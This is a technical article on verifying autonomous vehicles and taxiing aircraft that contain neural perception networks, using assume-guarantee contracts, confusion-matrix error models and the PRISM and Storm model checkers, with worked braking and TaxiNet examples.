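# Assume-guarantee contracts for neural components in probabilistic model checking

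## Background: model checking a system that contains a neural network

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to fail. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system in which some events happen at random, with stated probabilities, and a program called a model checker calculates the chance that the model ever reaches a bad state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the method from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct, to later work on airbags, pacemakers, satellites and wireless protocols. One analysis of Bluetooth handled models with more than $10^{10}$ states. They list systems with machine-learned components among the current difficulties.

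An aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera uses a neural network, as does a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. Nobody knows how to model the network and its camera directly, so engineers usually replace them with a small table of error probabilities. They treat the table as an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees when that assumption holds. They then run the model checker on the system with the table in it, and separately discharge the contract by showing, through proof or testing, that the real network errs no more often than the table specifies.

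### The closed loop

All these systems run the same cycle, called the closed loop. A sensor measures the surroundings, a perception network turns the measurement into an estimate, a controller picks a command, and the vehicle moves, which changes what the sensor measures next. The notation below follows *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025).

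| Symbol | Meaning | In a braking car |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | true state of the system | distance to the obstacle, and speed |
| $\rho$ | sensor | camera |
| $r$ | sensor reading | one image |
| $p$ | perception network | object detector |
| $y$ | estimate | "obstacle" or "no obstacle" |
| $g$ | controller | braking rule |
| $u$ | command | braking power |
| $f$ | dynamics | laws of motion |

One turn of the loop at time $t$ is then

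$$r_t \sim \rho(s_t), \qquad y_t = p(r_t), \qquad u_t = g(y_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The sensor makes the whole loop random, even if $p$, $g$ and $f$ are all deterministic functions. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues explain why in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which studies TaxiNet, a network that an experimental Boeing system uses to estimate an airplane's position relative to the centre line of a taxiway. The same position can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and temporary sensor faults, so $\rho(s)$ is a probability distribution over images.

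The braking car in the table is a simplified version of an emergency braking system that Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) verified in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. In their model, the distance shrinks in each time step by speed times step length, and the speed shrinks by braking power times step length. If the network detects nothing, the car does not brake.

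### Why the camera and the network stay out of the model

The controller and the dynamics are fairly easy to encode for a model checker, but perception is harder, partly because there are so many possible images. In the input language of PRISM, one of the two model checkers that appear most often in this field, variables are Booleans or integers from a finite range, and a state of the model is one value for each variable. A TaxiNet image has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. At the usual 256 levels per number, the number of possible images has more than 520,000 digits. By comparison, the large Bluetooth models had tens of billions of states.

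Some tools can reason about a network symbolically instead of listing images, but Watson and colleagues judge that they work only for networks of modest size, while perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters. Even a perfect tool would cover only $p$. The sensor $\rho$ would still need a formula describing every image it could produce at a given distance from an obstacle, including the effects of weather, glare and dirt.

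It is also hard to specify what a neural component should do. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that nobody can realistically write down, in terms of pixels, the property that an image shows a pedestrian, although a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as keeping 5 metres away from obstacles, is easy to write. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that unit tests, modular design and assume-guarantee reasoning all start from a specification of the component, which learned components lack.

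What rescues the analysis is that the controller never uses the image. It uses only $y$, and $y$ often has just a handful of possible values. The camera and the network together therefore amount to a map from true states to distributions over estimates:

$$\alpha(s)(y) = \Pr_{r \sim \rho(s)}\,[\,p(r) = y\,].$$

This map $\alpha$ is the perception model. The size of its table depends on the number of states and estimates, not on the number of parameters in the network. However, $\alpha$ is a claim about the world and needs supporting evidence.

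### Markov chains and the three-frame braking example

A Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, and a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, for each pair of states $s$ and $s'$. For each $s$, these probabilities sum to 1 over all $s'$. The next step depends only on the current state.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and has three camera frames in which a detection still lets it stop in time. In each frame the network misses the obstacle with probability 0.1. One detection is enough; three misses mean a collision. As a Markov chain this has five states:

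| From | To "stopped" | To the next frame | To "collision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Frame 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Frame 3 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| Stopped | 1 | – | 0 |
| Collision | 0 | – | 1 |

Once the chain enters "stopped" or "collision" it stays there. The quantity of interest is a reachability probability, the chance of ever arriving in a given set of states. Write $x_s$ for the chance of reaching "collision" from state $s$. It is 1 at "collision", 0 at "stopped", and everywhere else the average over the possible next states:

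$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, x_{s'}.$$

Working backwards, we get a collision probability of 0.1 from frame 3, $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ from frame 2, and 0.001 from frame 1, or one collision per thousand approaches. The chain's state does not record why an earlier frame failed, so a miss in frame 2 has probability 0.1 whatever happened in frame 1. If real misses in successive frames are not independent, the figure of 0.001 is wrong even if the equations are solved exactly.

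### Choices without probabilities

Some uncertainties cannot be assigned a justified probability. For example, a network might miss an obstacle with probability 0.1 in clear weather and 0.3 under glare, but nobody knows how often glare occurs. A Markov decision process (MDP) can model this situation. Each state has one or more actions, each with its own probability distribution over next states, and the model assigns no probability to the choice of action. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one action per state.

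A scheduler (also called a "policy" or "strategy") is a rule that picks an action at every point. Fixing a scheduler resolves every choice and gives the MDP a single collision probability. The model checker finds the minimum and maximum of this probability over all schedulers. With glare as a free choice in each frame, the collision probability lies between $0.1^3 = 0.001$ and $0.3^3 = 0.027$. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes such choices as a way to model an adversarial environment or an incomplete design. In a completed control system, the designer has no decisions left to make, so the relevant value is the worst case, here 0.027.

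A related model, the interval MDP, gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's board game to show how much such ranges can matter. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. When each face can have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the winning probability ranges from 0.43 to 0.80, a far larger effect than any change of strategy. Similar sensitivity is a concern in a braking model where the same error probability enters at every frame.

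### What PRISM and Storm take in and return

PRISM and Storm are free, general-purpose probabilistic model checkers. PRISM is the older of the two, and its current version, PRISM 4.11, dates from October 2026. Storm became open source in 2017. Both take two inputs, a model and a property. In PRISM's language, which Storm also accepts, the braking example looks like this:

```
dtmc
module braking
  k : [1..5] init 1;  // 1-3: frames, 4: stopped, 5: collision
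  [] k<=2 -> 0.9:(k'=4) + 0.1:(k'=k+1);
  [] k=3  -> 0.9:(k'=4) + 0.1:(k'=5);
  [] k>=4 -> true;
endmodule
label "error" = k=5;
```

The keyword `dtmc` declares a discrete-time Markov chain. Each line with an arrow is a command. The condition on the left determines when the command applies, and the right-hand side lists the possible new values with their probabilities. A larger model has several modules, such as one each for perception, the controller and the vehicle, and the tool combines them into a single chain.

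The property for this model is `P=? [ F "error" ]`, where `F` means "eventually". It gives the probability that the system ever reaches an error state, which is 0.001 here. PRISM's *The P operator* lists the main variants. `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` returns true or false instead of a number, and `F<=20` limits the property to the first 20 steps. For an MDP, the user writes `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?` to get the minimum or maximum probability, and the tool can also return a scheduler that attains it. In a safety analysis, that scheduler describes the worst case.

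These answers can be wrong for two reasons. The first is numerical. The usual algorithm starts from a rough guess for every $x_s$ and applies the equations repeatedly until the values settle, but Hensel and colleagues note that the standard version is unsound because it can stop too early. Storm offers safer variants and exact arithmetic. When Volk and colleagues relaxed the required precision from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1, their answer for the board game changed from 0.63 to 0.58. The second reason matters more for systems with neural networks. Even an exact answer is only as accurate as the model. The 0.1 in the second command came from a sunny afternoon, and PRISM cannot check whether it holds in other conditions.

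### From a confusion matrix to probabilities

That 0.1 has to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a confusion matrix, which developers of classifiers compute anyway. It is a table that counts, for each true state, how often the network returned each possible state. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and sorted the heading of the airplane into three classes:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right | Total |
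|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4748 | 2139 | 148 | 7035 |
| Left | 91 | 2010 | 0 | 2101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1017 | 1972 |

To turn a row into probabilities, divide each count by the row's total. With $C(s,y)$ for the count in row $s$ and column $y$,

$$\alpha(s)(y) \approx \frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s,y')}.$$

An airplane that points straight ahead gets the correct estimate with probability 4748/7035 = 0.675, and the estimate "left" with probability 0.304. For one that points right, the correct estimate has probability only 0.516. The network's overall accuracy on heading, 70%, conceals this difference, and the difference matters in a closed loop because a wrong estimate makes the controller steer the wrong way from some states and not from others. (Some authors swap the axes. Badithela and colleagues put the true class in the columns, so that their columns sum to 1.)

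The row probabilities then combine with the controller and the dynamics to give the Markov chain of the whole loop:

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(s)(y).$$

The probability of moving to a given state is the sum of the probabilities of all estimates for which the controller's response would take the vehicle there. The braking example has only two estimates, and the row for "obstacle present" contains 0.9 and 0.1. As Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly, dividing counts by totals gives a sound estimate of $\alpha$ only if the test images are independent draws from the distribution of images that the system encounters in operation, and that distribution does not change over time.

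### The classical assume-guarantee rule

Splitting a system in two and checking the halves separately is much older than neural perception. Model checkers for ordinary software needed it because the number of states of a combined system is the product of the numbers for its parts. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, give the simplest version, for two components $M_1$ and $M_2$ and a safety property $P$ (here a property, not the transition probabilities above). It contains no probabilities. The notation $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle P \rangle$ means that any system which contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. The rule is

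$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle P \rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle}{\langle \mathit{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P \rangle}$$

where $M_1 \parallel M_2$ is the two components running together and *true* stands for no assumption at all. If $M_1$ is safe whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ makes $A$ hold in any surroundings, then the combination is safe. The statement $A$ has two roles, which can confuse a newcomer: it is an assumption for $M_1$ and a guarantee for $M_2$.

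The rule is sound because $M_2$ enforces $A$ in every environment, including alongside $M_1$, where $A$ ensures $P$. It is also trivially complete, since one can always choose $M_2$ itself as $A$, but that choice saves no work. The rule is useful when $A$ is much smaller than $M_2$ but still conservative, meaning that it includes every behaviour of $M_2$. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu call finding such an $A$ by hand "highly non-trivial".

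In the braking car, $M_1$ is the controller with the vehicle, $M_2$ is the camera with the network, and $P$ is the absence of a collision. A natural candidate for $A$ is "at least one of the three frames yields a detection". A model checker confirms the left-hand premise, since one detection is enough to stop the car. The right-hand premise is false because a network that misses one frame in ten will eventually miss three in a row, and a single such run refutes $A$. The classical rule therefore gives no conclusion about this car, which stops safely in 999 approaches out of 1,000, just as it would give none about a car that stopped in one out of ten.

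Every perception network of practical interest sometimes makes errors, so this failure is the normal case. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) likewise describes the wider tradition of contracts as offering no complete or straightforward way to specify and verify vision-based systems. To be useful here, $A$ has to allow some errors and specify which ones and how many.

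## What a contract for a neural component says, and how to derive one from system safety

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) defines a contract by two sets of behaviours, the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours either falls outside $A$ or lies in $G$, so the guarantee need not hold when the assumption fails. One contract refines another, and can replace it, if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For a perception network, $A$ usually describes operating conditions, such as daylight and a clean lens, and $G$ limits the network's errors.

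In practice, the assumption is often unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examined the assumptions behind published guarantees for computer-controlled machines and found that explicit assumptions about perception support safety guarantees less often than one would expect. They more regularly accompany claims about feasibility and performance.

### Three ways to allow errors

A hard error bound gives each true state $s$ a set $M(s)$ of acceptable estimates and requires every estimate to lie in it. For example, $M(s)$ might contain all estimates within 20 cm of the true distance from the lane centre. The bound doesn't specify how likely each estimate is, so the model checker treats the estimate as a nondeterministic choice from $M(s)$ and looks for the worst case.

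A per-state probability bound limits how often each estimate occurs in each true state:

$$\ell(s,y) \;\le\; \alpha(s)(y) \;\le\; u(s,y).$$

The closed loop becomes a Markov chain if the two limits coincide and an interval MDP if they differ. PRISM and Storm can work with both. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, a recent example of the probabilistic approach, aims to build a sound model of perception from sample runs, derive a safety guarantee from it, and then validate that guarantee against deployment data.

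The remaining option attaches one probability to whole runs: with probability at least $c$, a run satisfies "$A$ implies $G$". This is convenient to test, because one can simulate many runs and count. But logic counts an implication as true whenever its left side is false, which can make the figure very misleading. Suppose the assumption holds in 10 runs out of 100, and the guarantee in 5 of those 10. The other 90 runs pass automatically, so the contract holds with probability 0.95, yet the network fails in half of the runs in which anyone relies on it. In general,

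$$\Pr(A \Rightarrow G) = 1 - \Pr(A)\,\bigl(1 - \Pr(G \mid A)\bigr).$$

If the assumption holds in only 4% of test runs, a network that never meets the guarantee still has $\Pr(A \Rightarrow G) = 0.96$. The problem shows when the system moves to a place where the assumption always holds. In the first example, this raises the failure rate from 5% to 50%. A published value of $\Pr(A \Rightarrow G)$ therefore tells the reader little without $\Pr(A)$. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the probabilities inside $A$ and $G$, as limits on particular quantities at particular times, and keeping the implication non-probabilistic.

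### Why test accuracy is not a guarantee

The network's accuracy on a test set, which developers usually already know, cannot serve as $G$. The test set fixes the mix of states in advance, but in operation the controller determines which states the vehicle visits.

Suppose a lane-keeping network errs on 1% of images taken near the lane centre and on 40% of images taken near the edge. On a test set with 95% centre images, its accuracy is 97%. With this network, a controller that holds the car close to the centre encounters errors about 1% of the time, while a sluggish controller that lets the car spend half its time near the edge encounters them about 20% of the time. A wrong estimate can also lead to more errors by pushing the car towards the edge.

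Accuracy also counts all errors alike. If 99% of test images show an empty road, a braking network that never reports an obstacle is 99% accurate. In other systems, many errors are harmless because the controller would have issued the same command anyway. A usable guarantee has to be specific to each true state and reflect what the controller does with a wrong estimate.

### Generating the weakest assumption

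The controller and the dynamics determine which perception errors matter for safety, and engineers have models of both. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use these models, without the network or any images, to compute the weakest (least demanding) assumption on perception under which the system is safe.

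The case study is an airplane taxiing with TaxiNet. The airplane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The coarsest model has three positions, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line, and three headings, with boundaries at roughly 11.7 degrees. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. It receives one of nine estimates (three positions times three headings) and maps exactly three of them to each command.

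Starting from the centre with a straight heading, the airplane can reach seven true states. Their listing of the model gives the following requirements:

| True position | True heading | Commands that avoid an error | Estimates allowed, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | any | 9 |
| Centre | Left | straight, right | 6 |
| Centre | Right | straight, left | 6 |
| Left | Straight | straight, right | 6 |
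| Left | Left | right | 3 |
| Right | Straight | straight, left | 6 |
| Right | Right | left | 3 |

When the airplane is on the centre line with a straight heading, the network may report any estimate for one step. When the airplane is at the right-hand side and heading right, only a left turn keeps it safe. Three estimates produce a left turn, so the two that are incorrect are harmless.

One could fill in the table by hand for a model this small, but the algorithm can do it for any finite model. It first checks that the system is safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults in the controller itself.

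1. Combine the controller and dynamics with an automaton that enters an error state whenever the airplane breaks a safety property. Hide all events except those that perception takes part in: updates of the true state, and estimates.
2. Propagate the error backwards. If a hidden event or an update of the true state can lead from some state into the error state, that state becomes an error too. Perception can influence the airplane only through its estimates, so it has no way to block such a move.
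3. Make the result deterministic by merging all states that the same sequence of events can reach. A merged state counts as an error if any of its members does.
4. Send all event sequences that the controller and dynamics never produce to an extra state without restrictions.
5. Delete the error state and every transition into it. What remains is the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception system satisfies this assumption exactly when the complete system is safe. The assumption therefore does not rule out any network that would keep the system safe.

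The assumption for use during operation takes a modest amount of time to compute. With three positions, the controller and dynamics together have 99 states, the assumption has 7, and computing it takes less than a tenth of a second. With 101 positions, which give the network 303 possible outputs, the controller and dynamics have 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and computing it takes 82 seconds.

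#### Using the assumption to test, train and monitor

Each row of the table is also a local specification, which an engineer can test on single labelled images without simulating a sequence. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that satisfies all the local specifications also satisfies the assumption. They suggest training with the same relaxed target, so that the network is not penalised for harmless errors, but leave testing this to future work. Their industry partner uses the specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

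None of this proves that the network satisfies the contract, and they consider a formal proof infeasible. They propose enforcing the assumption at runtime instead, with a monitor that checks the network's estimates and aborts as soon as one falls outside the allowed set.

The monitor has no access to the airplane's true position, which is why the network is needed to estimate it. The monitor therefore uses a version of the assumption that mentions only estimates. This version is generally stricter, and for some systems it permits nothing at all. Here it is no stricter than the original, because the model's starting point is known and its dynamics are deterministic, so the commands issued so far determine the airplane's position. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven rows of the table. If the model included gusty wind, this correspondence would no longer hold, and the monitor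 would have to reject more estimates.

The monitor was added to a PRISM model, with error rates measured on TaxiNet images, to find out how often it would intervene. PRISM confirmed that the monitored airplane never breaks either safety property. In this model, the probability of an abort tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

With the error rates in the listing, an airplane at the centre with a straight heading makes a needless right turn with probability 0.29, mostly because the network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. That turn puts the airplane in the last row of the table, where the network fails to trigger the necessary left turn with probability 0.26. Over all paths, the monitor aborts within two steps with probability 0.077 and within ten steps with probability about 0.49. The airplane is safe in the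 sense that it stops, but it will rarely reach the runway.

### Perception contracts

A car's position and heading vary continuously, so nobody can list its states and mark the dangerous ones. Perception contracts replace the list with an invariant, a set $I$ of states that the vehicle never leaves as long as perception is perfect. A pair consisting of a true state $s$ and an estimate $y$ is acceptable if the controller, acting on $y$, keeps the vehicle in $I$. A perception contract is a condition $C(s,y)$ that admits only acceptable pairs:

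$$s \in I \ \text{ and } \ C(s,y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(s, g(y)) \in I.$$

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a system is safe if the model of the vehicle and its surroundings covers everything the real ones can do, the invariant $I$ excludes all unsafe states, and the network's estimates satisfy $C$ in every state the system reaches. The proof is by induction over time steps, with each acceptable estimate leading to another state in $I$.

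The earlier paper *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into cells and gives each cell a ball of acceptable estimates. Linear regression on the network's outputs sets the centre of the ball, capturing the network's typical bias in that cell. The radius comes from the safety requirement. An optimisation program searches for the estimate nearest the centre that would make the controller leave the invariant, and the radius stops just short of it. The ball describes how much error the system tolerates and need not contain all the estimates the network produces.

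They separately measure the fraction of estimates that fall inside the ball, which they call precision. They simulated an electric vehicle using the lane-detection network LaneNet on a lane 4 metres wide. For each cell, they collected at least 300 images and counted the estimates inside the ball. By a standard statistical inequality, the true fraction is at most 0.062 below the measured one, with 90% confidence. With the finest of three grids, which had 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several cells.

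Precision was lowest when the car was at the centre of the lane with a straight heading, which is where it was safest. The invariant required that the tracking error never grow, so a car with no error could satisfy it only with nearly perfect estimates. When Hsieh and colleagues relaxed the invariant to require only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the low precision at the centre disappeared. The two remaining regions of low precision contain the truly unsafe states. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, because their test images came from a uniform distribution over positions and headings, which may not match the distribution of states the car visits on the road.

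#### Learning contracts from examples

Astorga and colleagues replace the ball, which is a crude shape, with a decision tree learned in rounds. A learner proposes a tree that accepts all harmless pairs in the training data. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it as a negative example and proposes a new tree.

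They trained on 24,144 pairs for the same lane-keeping car and 7,733 for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. With a relaxed invariant and a car whose speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the procedure found a contract in all 40 regions of the state space. In the regions where all training images were harmless, this took 15 rounds and 321 seconds on average. They also compared their trees with the earlier balls on the car at constant speed:

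| | Balls of Hsieh and colleagues | Decision trees of Astorga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 97.6 s |
| Harmless training pairs accepted, regions with only harmless pairs | 94.7% | 99.98% |
| Harmless training pairs accepted, other regions | 50.9% | 100% |

One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and points slightly towards it. For nearly correct estimates, it requires only that the heading error stay below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees) and that the heading and distance errors add up to less than 0.163. Both limits are one-sided, unlike a hand-written tolerance such as "within 10 centimetres and 5 degrees". Errors in the opposite direction make the car steer back to the centre more strongly, and the contract leaves them unrestricted in this branch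 of the tree.

A perception contract also covers states other than the one in which an image was taken. In one example, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detected only two and placed the car in the left one. This mistake violated the invariant at a higher speed but not at low speed. The contract rejects the estimate at either speed, whereas a test that checked only whether the slow car stayed in its lane would have accepted it.

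On new simulated runs, 800 with the car and 400 with the robot, the contracts correctly separated harmless from harmful pairs in at least 99.9% of cases in regions with only harmless training pairs, and in 80% to 99% of cases elsewhere. All these tests used the relaxed invariant. Sometimes the solver returned only false alarms because of rounding. The tool then accepted the contract, which Astorga and colleagues acknowledge is not technically a proof.

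### Restricting the operating conditions

If no contract can cover the network's actual errors, one can improve the network or strengthen the assumption. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated the strengthening of assumptions for a landing aircraft and for a drone that flies through gates. Their algorithm identifies conditions under which the system is safe and others, such as a low sun, under which it might be unsafe.

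Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended the approach from staying in a safe set to converging on a target, in this case a glide path that starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. Their contract's conformance condition requires the network's estimate to lie in $M(s)$ for every state and every environment under consideration. Its correctness condition requires the aircraft to approach the glide path whichever estimate in $M(s)$ it receives. The algorithm fits $M$ to sampled images and checks correctness, and if the check fails, it removes some lighting conditions and starts again. For simulated images and for Google Earth views of two airports, it found ranges of conditions in which the landing system passed.

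However, the convergence proof requires conformance in every case, while sampling establishes only that, at a chosen confidence level, conformance holds for at least a chosen fraction of draws. A landing involves many images, any of which may fall in the remaining fraction.

Other researchers have used such error sets in the controller. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) builds a set of possible estimates from simulated failures and designs a controller to withstand them, but does not guarantee that the set is complete. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) works in the opposite direction, mapping each estimate to a set that should contain the true value. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also works back from an observation to the states that could have caused it, then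 uses a risk measure to correct the estimate.

### From a collision limit to a permitted miss rate

A safety requirement usually comes with a number, and one can work backwards from a number as well. In the three-frame braking example, a miss rate of $p$ in each frame gives a collision probability of $p^3$. Suppose the manufacturer allows one collision in 10,000 approaches. Then

$$p^3 \le 0.0001 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le \sqrt[3]{0.0001} \approx 0.046.$$

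The network from the example has a miss rate of 0.1, so it would have to cut its misses by more than half. Or the engineers could extend the detection range so that the network gets four frames instead of three, which would make a miss rate of 0.1 just good enough. With only two frames, the miss rate would have to fall to 0.01.

The three rates need not be equal. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the miss rates at decreasing distance, the requirement is $p_1 p_2 p_3 \le 0.0001$, which rates of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 also satisfy. These rates suit a camera that sees nearby obstacles better than distant ones. The requirement derived from the system defines a region of acceptable error rates, and the developers can choose the point in it that is easiest to reach.

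Each rate has to hold even after earlier misses. If one dirty lens causes all three misses together, the miss rate in the first frame would have to be 0.0001.

The calculation also shows when an assumption becomes necessary. The worst case under glare, 0.027, is far above the limit, and improving the network's performance in clear weather does not lower it. The developers can either bring the miss rate under glare below 0.046 or add "no glare" to the assumption, in which case the contract guarantees nothing when the sun is low. They also need a second guarantee, on false alarms, because a network that always reports an obstacle has a miss rate of zero but keeps the car from ever moving.

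One can also keep the network as it is and solve for something else. Watson and colleagues fix the error rates and compute which starting conditions keep the failure probability below a limit. In the braking example, the collision probability was 0.001 from frame 1 and 0.1 from frame 3. If $q$ is the share of approaches that begin in frame 3 and all others begin in frame 1, a limit of 0.002 requires

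$$0.001\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q \le 0.002,$$

so $q$ may be at most about 1%. This is a requirement on the road and the speed limit, since it restricts how often obstacles may appear late.

### What a broken hard contract leaves

Watson and colleagues object that non-probabilistic contracts impose obligations on the network but cannot quantify safety if the network fails to meet them. The safety theorem for perception contracts requires every estimate to comply, so it no longer applies after one violation. Even if a network complies on 99.9% of images, independently each time, a run of 400 images, about the length of the 20-second test drives with the lane-keeping car, contains at least one violation with probability 0.33.

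If the contract is sound, every system failure involves a violation, so the probability of a violation is an upper limit on the probability of failure. How loose that limit is depends on the contract. Suppose the braking network's contract requires a detection in every frame until the car has stopped. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 breaks this contract in one approach out of ten, but only one in a hundred of those approaches ends in a collision. The weakest assumption for the same car is "at least one detection in three frames", and the network breaks this assumption exactly when the car crashes, with probability 0.001. The two probabilities also match in the coarse taxiway model, where 0.49 is both the probability that the monitor aborts within ten steps and the probability that an airplane without a monitor would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

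The objection therefore applies to hard contracts used alone, and most strongly to simple bounds in each state, which forbid many errors that the vehicle would survive. It is weaker against a weakest assumption combined with a measured violation rate, which Păsăreanu and colleagues used as input to PRISM. But that rate came from a table of error probabilities for each true state. Dangerous errors can be identified from a hard contract without any data, but finding out how often the network makes them requires measuring it.

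## Confusion-matrix models of perception

In the TaxiNet case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues build a perception model from such measurements and connect it to a controller and a simple model of the airplane. They then use PRISM to compute how likely the airplane is to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

### From test images to a PRISM model

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that estimates the airplane's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to that line in degrees. On the test images, its average errors are about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The controller in the model distinguishes only a few cases, so Păsăreanu and colleagues sort the true values and the network's outputs into bins. Five position bins, each 3.2 metres wide, cover the taxiway up to 8 metres either side of the line. Three heading bins, each about 23 degrees wide, cover headings up to 35 degrees either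 side. The network's outputs always stay within these limits, so they can never indicate that the airplane has left the taxiway, although the airplane in the model can leave it.

The position counts, from the extended version of the study, are:

| True position | Est. far left | Est. left | Est. centre | Est. right | Est. far right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 101 | 145 | 152 | 0 | 0 | 398 |
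| Left | 11 | 992 | 1686 | 4 | 0 | 2693 |
| Centre | 0 | 40 | 3440 | 604 | 0 | 4084 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 1119 | 2173 | 8 | 3304 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 151 | 254 | 224 | 629 |

TaxiNet correctly classifies 84% of images in which the airplane is centred, but only 25% of those in which it is far left. When the airplane is off-centre, the network's mistakes mostly place it too close to the centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute this to training data in which the airplane mainly follows the line. They say the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as confusing the left side with the right, though the table shows eight exceptions among some 7,000 off-centre images.

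Dividing the heading counts given earlier by their row totals produces the second half of the perception model:

| True heading | Est. straight | Est. left | Est. right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

In PRISM, each row becomes one command. The excerpt below, shortened and with simpler variable names than the original, follows a centred airplane that the network wrongly believes to be heading left:

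```
// position: 0 centre, 1 left, 2 right, 3 far left, 4 far right
// heading and command: 0 straight, 1 left, 2 right; -1 is an error
[] t=1 & pos=0 -> 0.842:(ep'=0)&(t'=2) + 0.010:(ep'=1)&(t'=2)
                + 0.148:(ep'=2)&(t'=2);
[] t=2 & hd=0  -> 0.675:(eh'=0)&(t'=3) + 0.304:(eh'=1)&(t'=3)
                + 0.021:(eh'=2)&(t'=3);
[] t=3 & ep=0 & eh=1 -> (cmd'=2)&(t'=4);
[] t=4 & pos=0 & hd=0 & cmd=2 & k<N
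                     -> (pos'=2)&(hd'=2)&(t'=1)&(k'=k+1);
[] t=4 & hd=2 & cmd=2 & k<N -> (hd'=-1)&(t'=5);
```

The variable `t` orders the stages of the loop: estimate the position, estimate the heading, choose a command, move. The last line encodes one of the possible failures, a right turn by an airplane that already points right. The counter `k` starts at 1 and the airplane moves only while `k` is below `N`, so `N=4` means three moves. The query `P=? [ F pos=-1 ]` computes the probability of leaving the taxiway, and `P=? [ F hd=-1 ]` computes the probability that the heading exceeds 35 degrees.

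### Two control steps by hand

The model is small enough to check without a computer. The controller picks its command from the two estimates:

| Estimated position | Est. straight | Est. left | Est. right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | straight | right | left |
| Left or far left | right | right | straight |
| Right or far right | left | straight | left |

The airplane starts on the centre line with a straight heading. The model treats the two estimates as independent, so each pair has the product of the two probabilities:

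| | Est. straight (0.675) | Est. left (0.304) | Est. right (0.021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Est. centre (0.842) | 0.5684 | 0.2560 | 0.0177 |
| Est. left (0.010) | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Est. right (0.148) | 0.0999 | 0.0450 | 0.0031 |

Adding up the cells that lead to the same command gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr(\text{straight}) &= 0.5684 + 0.0002 + 0.0450 = 0.6136,\\
\Pr(\text{left}) &= 0.0177 + 0.0999 + 0.0031 = 0.1207,\\
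\Pr(\text{right}) &= 0.2560 + 0.0068 + 0.0030 = 0.2658.
\end{aligned}$$

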